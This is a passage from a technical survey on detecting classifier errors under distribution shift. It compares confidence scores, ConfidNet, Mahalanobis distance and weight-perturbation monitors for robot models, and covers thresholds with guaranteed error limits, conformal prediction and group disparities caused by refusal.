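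Changes in class proportions break the assumption that a wrong label tends to change when the image is slightly altered. Kalita and Singh trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with only 2% of the usual bird and cat images and tested it on equal numbers of every class. It recognized only 9% of the birds and cats, but its labels for them stayed the same under 82% of the alterations. The classifier had learned to favour the common classes, and slight blur or rotation does not correct that.

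Altered copies of an image can be more useful for improving the confidence score than for testing it. Kalita and Singh averaged the probabilities over flipped and slightly shifted copies of clean CIFAR-10 images, and the average detected errors better than the original confidence, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920.

### Changing the weights of a robot's model

Some models have no softmax confidence. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, a robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and returns a series of arm movements. Many of these models generate the movements from random noise and give no probability for them. One way to monitor them is to generate movements several times from different noise and measure how much they vary. But movements can also vary harmlessly when there are several good ways to pick up a cup, and a model that misunderstands the scene can repeat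 the same wrong movement every time.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, keep the noise fixed and change the model instead. They chose this over Monte Carlo dropout partly because many pretrained robot models were not trained with dropout. Their method adds a small random matrix to selected weight matrices $W_0$:

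$$W = W_0 + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d_{\text{in}}}}\,AB^{\top}$$

$A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices of random numbers, $d_{\text{in}}$ is the number of inputs to the layer, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the change. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, $A$ and $B$ with 64 columns each need about 262,000 random numbers in total instead of 4.2 million. The robot follows the original model, while four altered versions predict movements for the same scene. The monitor computes the variance across all five predictions and averages it over recent steps. A high average suggests that training did not determine what the robot should do in this situation.

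Lee and Har tested the monitor in 6,000 simulated attempts at tasks in which they moved objects, changed the surroundings or altered the objects' appearance. Changing the weights gave an average AUROC of 0.866 for detecting failed attempts, compared with 0.814 for sampling movements from different noise, and scored higher in all 12 groups of tasks.

How a monitor summarizes the movements also matters. An existing method, action conditional entropy, uses the same noise-based samples but measures how widely the predicted hand positions spread through space. It averaged 0.843 and beat the weight changes in six of the 12 groups. A different summary can therefore close more than half of the 0.052 gap between the two averages without changing the weights.

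Lee and Har tested a real robot, trained to put a green cup in a box, with a black cup instead, and it failed in 20 of 50 attempts. Changing the weights gave an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.803 for noise-based sampling. That difference could be due to chance, because with so few attempts the standard error of the 0.862 is about 0.06. Random network distillation, which flags unfamiliar features, did best with 0.948, though it had averaged only 0.736 in the simulations. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliarity may be a better sign of failure when the robot has just one task.

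The method needs no further training of the model, but someone has to choose $\sigma$. The best value was 0.6 in the simulations and 0.1 on the real robot, where a value of 0.3 brought the AUROC down to 0.40, worse than chance. Lee and Har chose the real robot's setting using 20 successful and 10 failed attempts with the green cup. An operator with a new robot would therefore have to record some failures before relying on the monitor, and couldn't be sure that the same setting would suit a different shift.

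## How the monitors compare when the inputs change

Researchers usually test a new monitor on the problem they designed it for, so it is hard to tell from the published results how well it would work on other problems. In 2022 Jaeger and colleagues tested monitors from several research fields on a single benchmark, FD-Shifts, and later comparisons build on it.

| Data | Task | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|
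| iWildCam | Animals in camera-trap photographs | New camera sites, unknown species |
| BREEDS | ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes | New sub-classes |
| Camelyon | Tumour or normal tissue | Another hospital |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | Corruption, new sub-classes, unknown classes |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | Corruption, unknown classes |
| SVHN | Digits in house numbers | Unknown digits, unrelated photographs |

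For each data set, they trained a convolutional network and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They tested 12 monitors on the convolutional networks: softmax confidence, entropy, the largest logit, five scores based on 50 dropout runs, ConfidNet, two versions of DeepGamblers, and a trained confidence output that DeVries and Taylor proposed in 2018. On the transformers, they tested the first eight of these and the Mahalanobis distance.

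The table gives AURC × 1000 for three of the monitors on the convolutional networks, before and after the change. Lower values are better. A value of 143 means the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, was 14.3%.

| Change | Softmax confidence | Dropout-averaged confidence | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from another hospital | 10.1 → 143 | 6.93 → 151 | 5.04 → 132 |
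| Wildlife at new camera sites | 62.3 → 69.5 | 52.6 → 65.9 | 143 → 144 |
| New sub-classes (BREEDS) | 8.19 → 175 | 7.79 → 173 | 8.30 → 176 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5.62 → 93.0 | 5.23 → 81.4 | 5.32 → 88.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 70.2 → 289 | 67.0 → 269 | 72.7 → 290 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across the whole range of changes, but ConfidNet did beat it on tissue images, both before and after the change of hospital. At the new hospital, ConfidNet came first of all 12 monitors. On wildlife photographs it came last. Short training does not obviously explain that failure, because ConfidNet had eight passes through the wildlife images and only four through the tissue images. Its lead on tissue is also less certain than it appears, because results there varied so much between training runs that the researchers used ten runs instead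 of the usual five.

They treat softmax confidence from a single run and its average over dropout runs as two forms of the same baseline, and conclude that one or the other was best or nearly best except on unknown classes. But an operator has to choose one in advance, and results on familiar data can favor the wrong one. With the transformer on familiar tissue images, dropout averaging had an AURC × 1000 of 0.05, against 0.09 for the single run. At the new hospital, dropout averaging had 304 and the single run 62.5. Rankings also changed with the convolutional network, where the two versions of DeepGamblers had the lowest AURCs on familiar tissue but came tenth and eleventh of 12 at the new hospital.

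### More errors, or worse ranking of them

AURC rises when the classifier makes more errors or when the monitor ranks them less well. The study's accuracy and AUROC tables make it possible to separate these two effects. The last column below uses the AUGRC formula from the first section to estimate how much of the rise in AUGRC would have occurred if accuracy had fallen but AUROC had stayed the same. The estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over training runs and, for corruption, over five strengths.

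| Change (convolutional network, softmax confidence) | Accuracy | AUROC | Rise due to extra errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from another hospital | 94.0% → 73.9% | 0.892 → 0.712 | 58% |
| New sub-classes (BREEDS) | 92.7% → 63.6% | 0.938 → 0.780 | 67% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 94.3% → 72.8% | 0.937 → 0.865 | 76% |
| Wildlife at new camera sites | 76.2% → 73.2% | 0.891 → 0.903 | all |

In the first three rows, the extra errors account for more than half of the damage, and no monitor could have prevented them. The ranking improved slightly at the new camera sites and worsened most on the tissue images. There, an AUROC of 0.712 means that in about 29% of pairs of one wrong and one right diagnosis, the wrong one gets higher confidence, compared with 11% at the original hospitals.

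A better classifier can help more than a better monitor. On the new hospital's images, replacing softmax confidence with ConfidNet lowered the convolutional network's AURC × 1000 from 143 to 132. Keeping softmax confidence and switching to the transformer lowered it to 62.5. Jaeger and colleagues found that the transformers did better because they were more accurate, while their errors were about as hard to rank as those of the convolutional networks. On the wildlife photographs, the transformer was slightly worse.

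ConfidNet also does better when its ranking of errors is judged separately from its classifier's accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it came first of 12 by AUROC but eighth by AURC, because its weaker classifier cancelled the gain from better ranking. That classifier, which the researchers had trained with dropout, was right on 44.9% of these images, while the one used with softmax confidence was right on 47.4%. Entropy, tested with a classifier as accurate as ConfidNet's, had a worse AURC × 1000 than ConfidNet (308 against 290).

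Some of these rankings depend on using AURC as the metric. When Traub and colleagues replaced it with AUGRC, the leading monitors changed on most data sets, as the first section described, so small differences in the tables above are weak grounds for preferring one monitor. ConfidNet's poor result on wildlife is stronger evidence, because its AUROC there was 0.708, against 0.891 for softmax confidence, at almost the same accuracy.

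### Carrying an old threshold over to new images

As with the voice matcher on new telephones, a monitor can rank new images well while a threshold set on old data accepts far too many errors. Jaeger and colleagues tested this with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. They aimed for an error rate of at most 15% among accepted images and set the threshold with a procedure that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017. The procedure accepts as many validation images as possible while keeping the probability of exceeding the target below a chosen value $\delta$. On new but unshifted images, the error rate among accepted images stayed at or very near the target, even though the scores were uncalibrated. The guarantee failed as the images became more corrupted, though with stricter values of $\delta$ it held up to heavier corruption.

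A strict $\delta$ helps by leaving a safety margin, but that margin shrinks as the number of validation images grows and does not depend on the shift. If 700 of the 1,000 validation images pass, an error rate of 15% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a $\delta$ of one in 1,000 gives a margin of roughly four points. Corruption lowered the classifier's accuracy by 28 points on average. The monitor offsets part of that loss by rejecting more images, but a four-point margin will not cover much of the rest.

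### Why detectors of unknown classes miss ordinary errors

Functions designed to detect unknown classes did best on unknown classes and poorly on nearly everything else. The table shows AUROCs for the transformer on CIFAR-100. In the last two rows, the monitor must separate images of unknown classes from images of familiar classes that the classifier labelled correctly.

| What the monitor has to catch | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Mahalanobis distance |
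|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.830 |
| Errors on corrupted images | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.818 |
| Errors on new sub-classes | 0.818 | 0.769 | 0.576 |
| Unknown classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.919 | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| Unknown classes from TinyImageNet | 0.897 | 0.912 | 0.947 |

One reason is that researchers design and test these functions to find unfamiliar images instead of errors, as the first section explained. The other is that it is hard to detect both with a single score. Many ordinary errors happen when an image resembles two known classes, whereas an image of an unknown class often resembles none of them strongly. Three invented images illustrate the difficulty.

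| Image | Logits | Softmax confidence | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, ambiguous, labelled wrongly | 10, 9.8, 0 | 0.55 | 10 |
| Familiar, clear, labelled correctly | 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 6 |
| Unknown class | 3, 0, 0 | 0.91 | 3 |

The largest logit correctly ranks the unknown class lowest, but it ranks the ambiguous error above the correct prediction. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it easily detects the ambiguous error but gives the unknown class 91% confidence. Distances can also miss ambiguous errors, because an image halfway between two known classes can still lie close to many training images.

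In 2026, Kalita and Singh found that the largest logit and the energy score, $\ln\sum_c e^{z_c}$, detected ordinary errors less well than softmax confidence. They took convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, gave each a new final layer, and tested them on four data sets. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.804 for the largest logit and 0.784 for the energy score. On photographs of landscapes and buildings, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.686 and softmax confidence 0.892. They attribute the gap to the brief training of the final layer, which left the overall scale of the logits uncalibrated, so it may be narrower in fully trained networks.

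In the CIFAR-100 table, the Mahalanobis distance, a specialised detector, beats softmax confidence overall only if unknown classes are common enough. Its AUROC is 0.073 lower on ordinary errors and 0.024 or 0.050 higher on unknown classes. A monitor's AUROC over all failures is the average of its AUROCs for these two kinds of failure, weighted by their shares of the failures. The Mahalanobis distance therefore has the higher overall AUROC only if unknown classes cause more than about 75% of failures with the smaller gain, or 59% with the larger. Since this classifier mislabels 8.4% of familiar images, unknown classes would have to make up about 20% or 11% of all its inputs.

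The Mahalanobis distance is not always best on unknown classes either. With unknown species in the wildlife photographs, its AUROC was 0.713, while that of softmax confidence was 0.861. Softmax confidence also outperformed the disagreement between dropout runs, which in theory should be highest on unfamiliar inputs. When Jaeger and colleagues showed house numbers to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.958 and disagreement had 0.904.

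### Comparisons since 2025

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) extended the benchmark to 22 scores. They trained convolutional networks and fine-tuned transformers on four collections of small photographs. They added outside data sets, such as textures, street scenes and house numbers, and sorted them into near, middle and far by their distance from the training images in the features of CLIP, an image-and-text network. For each test, they report the group of scores that were not significantly different from the best.

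| What the monitor has to catch | Convolutional networks | Fine-tuned transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Softmax confidence and other probability scores | The same |
| Near data sets | Energy, largest logit | No consistent winner |
| Middle data sets | Angle to the class average, distance to the decision boundary, energy | Error in reconstructing the features from their main directions |
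| Far data sets | Angle to the class average, distance to the decision boundary, a nearest-neighbour score | Size of the features outside their main directions |

The top row agrees with the 2022 study and holds for both kinds of network. The other rows cover only part of what "shift" can mean. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare every outside image with familiar images that the classifier labelled correctly, so they measure how well a score separates outside data from known classes. They don't test whether a feature-based score would find the wrong labels among tissue images from another hospital. The older Camelyon and BREEDS results are still more relevant to that question, and in them the Mahalanobis distance did worse than softmax confidence.

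Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would suit a given network. In some networks, training pulls the features of each class into a tight cluster that lines up with the weights of the final layer. They measured how far this had gone in each network and used the results to shortlist about eight scores for it. When a rule learned on one family of convolutional networks was applied to another, its shortlists brought AUGRC 55% to 80% closer to the best achievable value than the strongest single score did. This comparison overstates the method's benefit because it uses the best score on each shortlist, and an operator would not know which one that was. Against random shortlists of the same length, the improvement was 36% for near and middle data sets and 65% for far ones. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted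 ones.

Which detector works best also depends on how the network was trained. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite a 2026 comparison by Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, who applied 21 detectors to 56 versions of one ImageNet network that differed only in their training. No detector was best for all 56 versions.

Medical images show the same split between detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that a 2023 benchmark by Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger found no score that beat softmax confidence across all sources of failure, while feature-based scores led in OpenMIBOOD, a 2025 benchmark for detecting out-of-distribution medical images. The two results do not conflict if OpenMIBOOD mainly measures how well a score recognises unfamiliar images. On retinal scans, Kalita and Singh found that entropy and softmax confidence performed almost equally, with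 AUROCs of 0.782 and 0.778. Their own consistency score, which checks whether a label stays the same when the image changes slightly, had an AUROC of 0.693.

The simple scores performed almost equally well on corrupted photographs in the 2026 results. Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, and the pooled AUROCs were 0.837 for entropy, 0.835 for softmax confidence and 0.828 for consistency. The pooled figures don't show that consistency did better on noisy images, as described in the previous section, and scored about 0.04 lower than the logit margin on blurred ones.

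### Which monitor for which change

| Change in the images | What the evidence favours | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, weather or compression | Softmax confidence or entropy | Firmly for small photographs, though the leading scores are close |
| Added noise | A check that blurs the image and compares the labels | Tentatively, from one study on CIFAR-10 |
| New sub-classes, cameras or hospitals | Softmax confidence | Fairly firmly as a default; ConfidNet did better on tissue |
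| Unknown classes similar to known ones | Largest logit or energy for convolutional networks, no clear choice for transformers | Moderately, and mostly on small photographs |
| Unknown classes unlike known ones | Scores based on features | Moderately; the best one depends on the network |
| New class proportions | Softmax probabilities corrected for the new proportions | By derivation, if each class looks the same as before; these benchmarks do not isolate it |

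Dropout averaging is not in the table because its effect depended on the network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it lowered the convolutional network's AURC × 1000 from 93.0 to 81.4, but the transformer's was 18.2 with dropout and 9.77 without it. CANARY, which combines confidence and distance as described in the previous section, is safe to add where training features are available, but it usually helps only a little.

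A labelled sample from the new site is a better guide than any of these rows. If the sample has 200 tissue images, the classifier's accuracy is 74% and the monitor's AUROC is near 0.71, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04. That is small enough to detect a monitor that has fallen to 0.5, but probably not to choose between softmax confidence at 0.712 and ConfidNet at 0.736.

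## Refusing uncertain cases under an error limit

With a labelled sample, an operator can also set the threshold below which the system refuses to answer and hands the case to a person. The operator can choose this threshold either by weighing the harm of an error against the harm of a refusal, or by fixing a limit on the error rate among accepted cases.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, refusals and correct recognitions, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs $C_e$ and a refusal costs $C_r$. If the most likely class has probability $p_{\text{top}}$, answering costs $(1-p_{\text{top}})\,C_e$ on average, while refusing always costs $C_r$. The system should therefore refuse when

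$$(1-p_{\text{top}})\,C_e > C_r, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p_{\text{top}} < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If a misread cheque costs a bank 50 euros and a clerk's check costs 2, the system should refuse cheques it reads with less than 96% confidence. With two classes, $p_{\text{top}}$ is at least one half, so refusing never saves money on average if it costs more than half as much as an error.

The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose missing a tumour has a loss of 20, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and asking a specialist has a loss of 0.5. If the probability of a tumour is $p$, the expected loss is $20p$ for answering "healthy" and $1-p$ for answering "tumour". The system should therefore ask the specialist whenever $p$ is between 2.5% and 50%. No single confidence threshold can reproduce this rule, because the system refuses an image that is 96% likely to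 be healthy but answers "tumour" when the probability of a tumour is 55%.

Chow's rule needs correct probabilities only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when a refusal counts a fifth as much as an error, it makes no difference whether the top class has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96. But if predictions with 85% confidence are right only 60% of the time, the system answers with an expected loss of 0.4 when it could refuse with a loss of 0.2. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

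### A threshold with a guaranteed error limit

It is often hard to put a number on how bad a refusal is, for instance when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore set a limit on the selective risk and try to accept as many cases as that limit allows.

Chow's rule and an error limit treat doubtful cases differently, because the rule applies to each case and the limit applies to the average. Suppose 900 cases each have a 1% chance of error and another 100 each have a 30% chance. The average is 3.9%, so a system with a 5% limit can accept all 1,000. Under Chow's rule, with a refusal counted as 5% as bad as an error, the system would refuse the 100 riskier cases.

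Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure takes a trained classifier, any confidence score and $m$ labelled cases. It sorts the cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. If $n$ cases pass and $e$ of them are wrong, it computes an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate by solving

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \delta'$$

The left side is the chance of seeing $e$ errors or fewer if the true error rate were $b$. If $b$ is below the limit, the procedure tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. It halves the remaining range each time, so it tries about $\log_2 m$ thresholds. With each threshold, there is another chance that a sample with unusually few errors will make the threshold appear to meet the limit when it doesn't, so the procedure divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ by the number of thresholds to get $\delta'$.

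With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^n = \delta'$. For 300 accepted cases and $\delta' = 0.05$, the bound is 0.99%, so 300 correct answers in a row show only that the error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. One error raises the bound to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. If the 300 cases come from a search that tries ten thresholds on 1,000 labelled cases, the bound with no errors is 1.75%.

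The correction for repeated tries has a gap because its proof treats each threshold as fixed, while the labels seen so far determine which threshold the search tries next. An engineer can avoid this problem by choosing all the candidate thresholds in advance and dividing $\delta$ by their number.

In the experiments, the guarantee held on test images from the same source. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the thresholds for a ResNet-50 network on about 25,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on about 25,000 others, with $\delta = 0.001$. In the top-5 task, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

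| Error limit | Top-5: accepted, error rate | Top-1: accepted, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 59.4%, 1.89% | 25.9%, 1.64% |
| 5% | 88.5%, 4.64% | 48.8%, 4.74% |

The 99.9% confidence refers to the draw of the labelled images. If many engineers repeated the procedure with fresh samples from the same source, at most about one in 1,000 would get a threshold whose true error rate exceeded the limit. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular image or ensure that the system will accept many cases. It holds for any confidence score, but the system must refuse more cases if the score is poor. When the system accepted 60% of images in a top-1 test, the error rate was 10% with softmax confidence and over 20% with a score based on dropout.

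### What a small labelled sample can certify

*ShiftGuard* applies the same binomial bound to a CIFAR-10 classifier, with all candidate thresholds fixed in advance. It covers 315 rules (five scores, 21 thresholds for each and three sample sizes), so each rule gets a failure probability of 0.05/315. With entropy as the score and a 5% error limit, the share of test images accepted grew with the number of labelled images.

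| Labelled images | Share of test images accepted |
|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% |
| 500 | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% |

With 1,000 labelled images, the error rate among accepted test images was 2.05%, well below the limit, because the correction for 315 rules makes every bound conservative. With 250 labelled images, a rule must accept at least 171 of them with no errors to be certified at the 5% limit. A threshold on entropy could be certified, but no threshold on a score based on feature distance could.

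ShiftGuard contains no test on shifted data, despite its name. It states that its certificates hold only if the labelled images and the later ones are independent draws from the same population, and that its experiments can't verify this for the official CIFAR-10 test set.

### How a change of mix breaks the guarantee

Suppose a system accepts easy cases with an error rate of 0.5% and hard cases with an error rate of 10%. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by their shares among accepted cases:

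$$R = \pi_{\text{easy}} \times 0.5\% + \pi_{\text{hard}} \times 10\%$$

| Easy and hard among accepted cases | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 95% and 5% | 0.975% |
| 50% and 50% | 5.25% |

With the same classifier, monitor and threshold, a certificate that the error rate is below 1% would be correct for the first mix but wrong by a factor of five for the second.

A good monitor reduces the effect of such a change because it refuses more of the hard cases. If it accepts 90% of easy inputs and 30% of hard ones, the share of hard cases among all inputs has to rise from 14% to 75% to produce the second mix. The share of inputs accepted then falls from 82% to 45%. An operator can see that fall without any labels, so a sudden rise in refusals is a useful warning. It is unreliable, though, because confident errors on a new kind of input don't raise the refusal rate.

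One way to protect against a change of mix is to certify each condition separately. A threshold that meets the limit for easy cases and for hard cases meets it for every mix of the two, as long as the error rate within each condition stays the same. In the example, this would require a much stricter threshold for the hard cases.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested certified thresholds on detectors that find cars in LiDAR data, which are distance measurements made with laser pulses. They chose thresholds under one condition and applied them unchanged under another, for instance moving from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. The limit applied to the share of wrong detections among those accepted in each frame, averaged over frames.

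With one score and a threshold chosen for a 10% limit, that share was 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. The AUROC did not fall (0.844 in clear weather, 0.856 in rain), but wrong detections rose from 33% to 42% of all detections and were spread differently over the frames. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) splits a selective classifier's shortfall into five sources. In its terms, this is deployment slack without added ranking error. Even where a stricter limit of 1% held after the move, the thresholds accepted at most 29% of the correct detections.

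These failures are less certain than they look, because frames from one drive show the same cars and road and so are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted whole recorded sequences instead of frames, only five of 240 tests were conclusive, and all five showed that the error rate met a 10% limit. So few were conclusive because, under the bound for error-free samples, showing an error rate below 1% at their confidence level takes at least 368 independent sequences without a wrong detection. The larger data set had 67 sequences for testing, at most 12 of them in rain. Twelve sequences without a wrong detection could show only that the error rate in rain is below about 26%.

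### Prediction sets instead of refusals

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label, and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability $1-\alpha$. The common version, split conformal prediction, scores each labelled calibration case by how badly its true label fits the classifier's output. A simple score is one minus the probability the classifier gives the true label. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest of the $n$ calibration scores. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is at most $\hat q$.

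With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 gets one label, and an image with 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 gets two.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90. This holds even if the classifier is poor, although the sets become larger. But if a new camera makes the true labels fit worse, more of the new cases' scores fall in the high ranks, and the sets leave out the true label more often than planned.

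Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for the share of prediction sets that contain the true label, which is different from the share of cases a system accepts. "Hit rate" is a clearer name. With a hit rate of 90%, fewer than 90% of single-label answers may be right. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 sets have one label, 200 have two, and all the two-label sets contain the true label. The 100 misses are then all among the 800 single-label sets, which gives those sets an error rate of 12.5%. A system that refuses whenever a set has more than one label would therefore exceed a 10% error limit.

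A related method, conformal risk control, limits the average of other losses. It requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, according to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026). Selective risk can move in either direction, because a stricter threshold can remove a right answer and keep a wrong one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to selective risk by measuring how stable the choice of threshold is.

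### Repairs for shifted data

No method can guarantee low error on arbitrary new data while answering every case. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a method whose guarantee otherwise assumes nothing about the data must either assume something about the shift or refuse some inputs. The following three repairs differ in what they require.

**Weighting.** Under covariate shift, the inputs change but each input keeps the same chance of having each label. The operator can then weight every old labelled case by how much more common such inputs have become:

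$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Tibshirani and colleagues applied this to conformal prediction in 2019, and Patel and Jung note that it restores the guarantee. In the mixture example, easy cases get a weight of 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, and hard cases get a weight of 0.50/0.05, or 10. The weighted error rate then averages 5.25%, the correct value.

Weighting makes the error estimate less precise. Of 300 accepted cases from the old mix, about 15 are hard, and these 15 carry half the total weight. The weighted sample is therefore only about as informative as 57 ordinary cases, and there is a 21% chance that none of the 15 is an error. In conformal prediction, if the new case has more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight, the prediction set must contain every label.

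Weighting also needs the ratio $w(x)$, which operators usually have to estimate from unlabelled new inputs. Weighting can't help with conditions absent from the old data, or when the relation between inputs and labels changes, for instance because blur makes two species look alike. Operators need labels from the new conditions to detect such a change.

**Adapting online.** If the true label arrives soon after each prediction, the system can correct itself. Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021 to change the miss rate $\alpha_t$ used for the next set after every case:

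$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one set in ten misses. Once $\alpha_t$ reaches zero, the sets contain every label and cannot miss. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1, the total number of misses therefore never exceeds a tenth of all cases by more than 11, however the data change.

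This guarantee applies only over the long run. $\alpha_t$ drifts upwards during an easy spell, so a sudden shift afterwards can cause a longer run of misses. The method makes up for these misses with sets that contain every label, which are useless to the user. It also needs labels for all cases, but in many workplaces a person checks only the cases the system refused, so errors among the accepted cases go undetected. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) instead requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the selective risk over that period.

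A small labelled sample from the new population restores the ordinary conformal guarantee, because calibration cases and later cases are exchangeable again. But the misses can still fall mostly where they do the most harm. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that has memorized 90% of a population and fails on the rest. Its prediction sets can reach a 90% hit rate by always containing the true label for the first group and never for the second.

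The method splits the new labels into two parts. It trains an audit model on the first part, which uses the input and signals such as confidence or distance to the training data to predict whether the old classifier is right. With two classes, if the audit model gives the old classifier a 70% chance of being right, the old classifier's label gets a probability of 0.7 and the other label gets 0.3. The method then uses the second part to calibrate prediction sets built from these revised probabilities.

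Zhou and colleagues tested this on tissue images, 90% from the hospital that supplied the training data and 10% from another. They used 200 to 2,000 labels. Every method reached the intended overall hit rate of 90%, but standard conformal prediction fell well short of 90% on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audit raised the hit rate on those images while keeping the sets small. Retraining the classifier on the new labels gave sets that were too large and no better matched to the difficulty of each image.

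The method requires no assumption about how the data changed, but later cases must come from the same new population as the labelled cases. It also leaves fewer labels for calibration. The actual hit rate varies between calibration samples, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points for 200 cases and 3.0 for 100. Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation is the quality of the audit model, since a good one is hard to train on very few labels.

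### Refusal can widen gaps between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested refusal on five data sets in which classifiers learn misleading shortcuts. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so the classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid and miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

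Raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy on all five data sets. In recognizing hair colour in photographs of celebrities, however, it lowered accuracy for the worst group. On a language task, refusing half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Dropout-based confidence gave similar results.

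To explain this, Jones and colleagues use a signed margin, which equals the confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ removes the cases with margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ and leaves the two tails. In this invented example, the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 1.

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy without refusal | Accuracy with refusal | Share accepted |
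|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| B | −0.2 | 42% | 35% | 33% |

In group B, more of the confident predictions are wrong than right, so removing the uncertain ones lowers the group's accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions that includes the normal, accuracy rises with the threshold if it is above 50% before any cases are refused, and falls if it is below 50%. The overall error rate can still meet its limit if group B is a small part of the population.

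They also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst group, so refusal was adding to the disparity.

Training the classifier to minimize the loss of its worst group instead of the average loss gave the groups similar accuracies before any cases were refused. Refusing uncertain cases then improved the worst group's accuracy along with the average, though small gaps to the reference remained on two data sets. This training needs group labels, which are not always available.

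A system that is equally accurate for two groups may still refuse one more often, and the people it refuses then wait longer or go without the service. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* warns that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for turning away people it would prefer not to serve.

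## Estimating accuracy on new data without labels

Before a hospital relies on a tissue classifier built elsewhere, it may want to know what share of the outputs on its own slides will be right. Estimating this single number for a whole batch is a different task from judging each output. In the first section, the monitor that gave 0.80 to all ten cases couldn't distinguish the two errors from the correct outputs, but its average exactly matched the accuracy of 80%. The monitor that ranked the cases perfectly overestimated the accuracy at almost 99%.

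Researchers score estimators of accuracy by the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, averaged over many shifted data sets. Each data set counts as one case, so an estimator with a small average error can still be badly wrong on one of them, such as the data from a particular hospital.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

As the section on classifier confidence explained, the same images and logits from a new camera are compatible with an accuracy of either 85% or 60%. An estimator that uses only those images and logits and the old labelled data must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in at least one of them.

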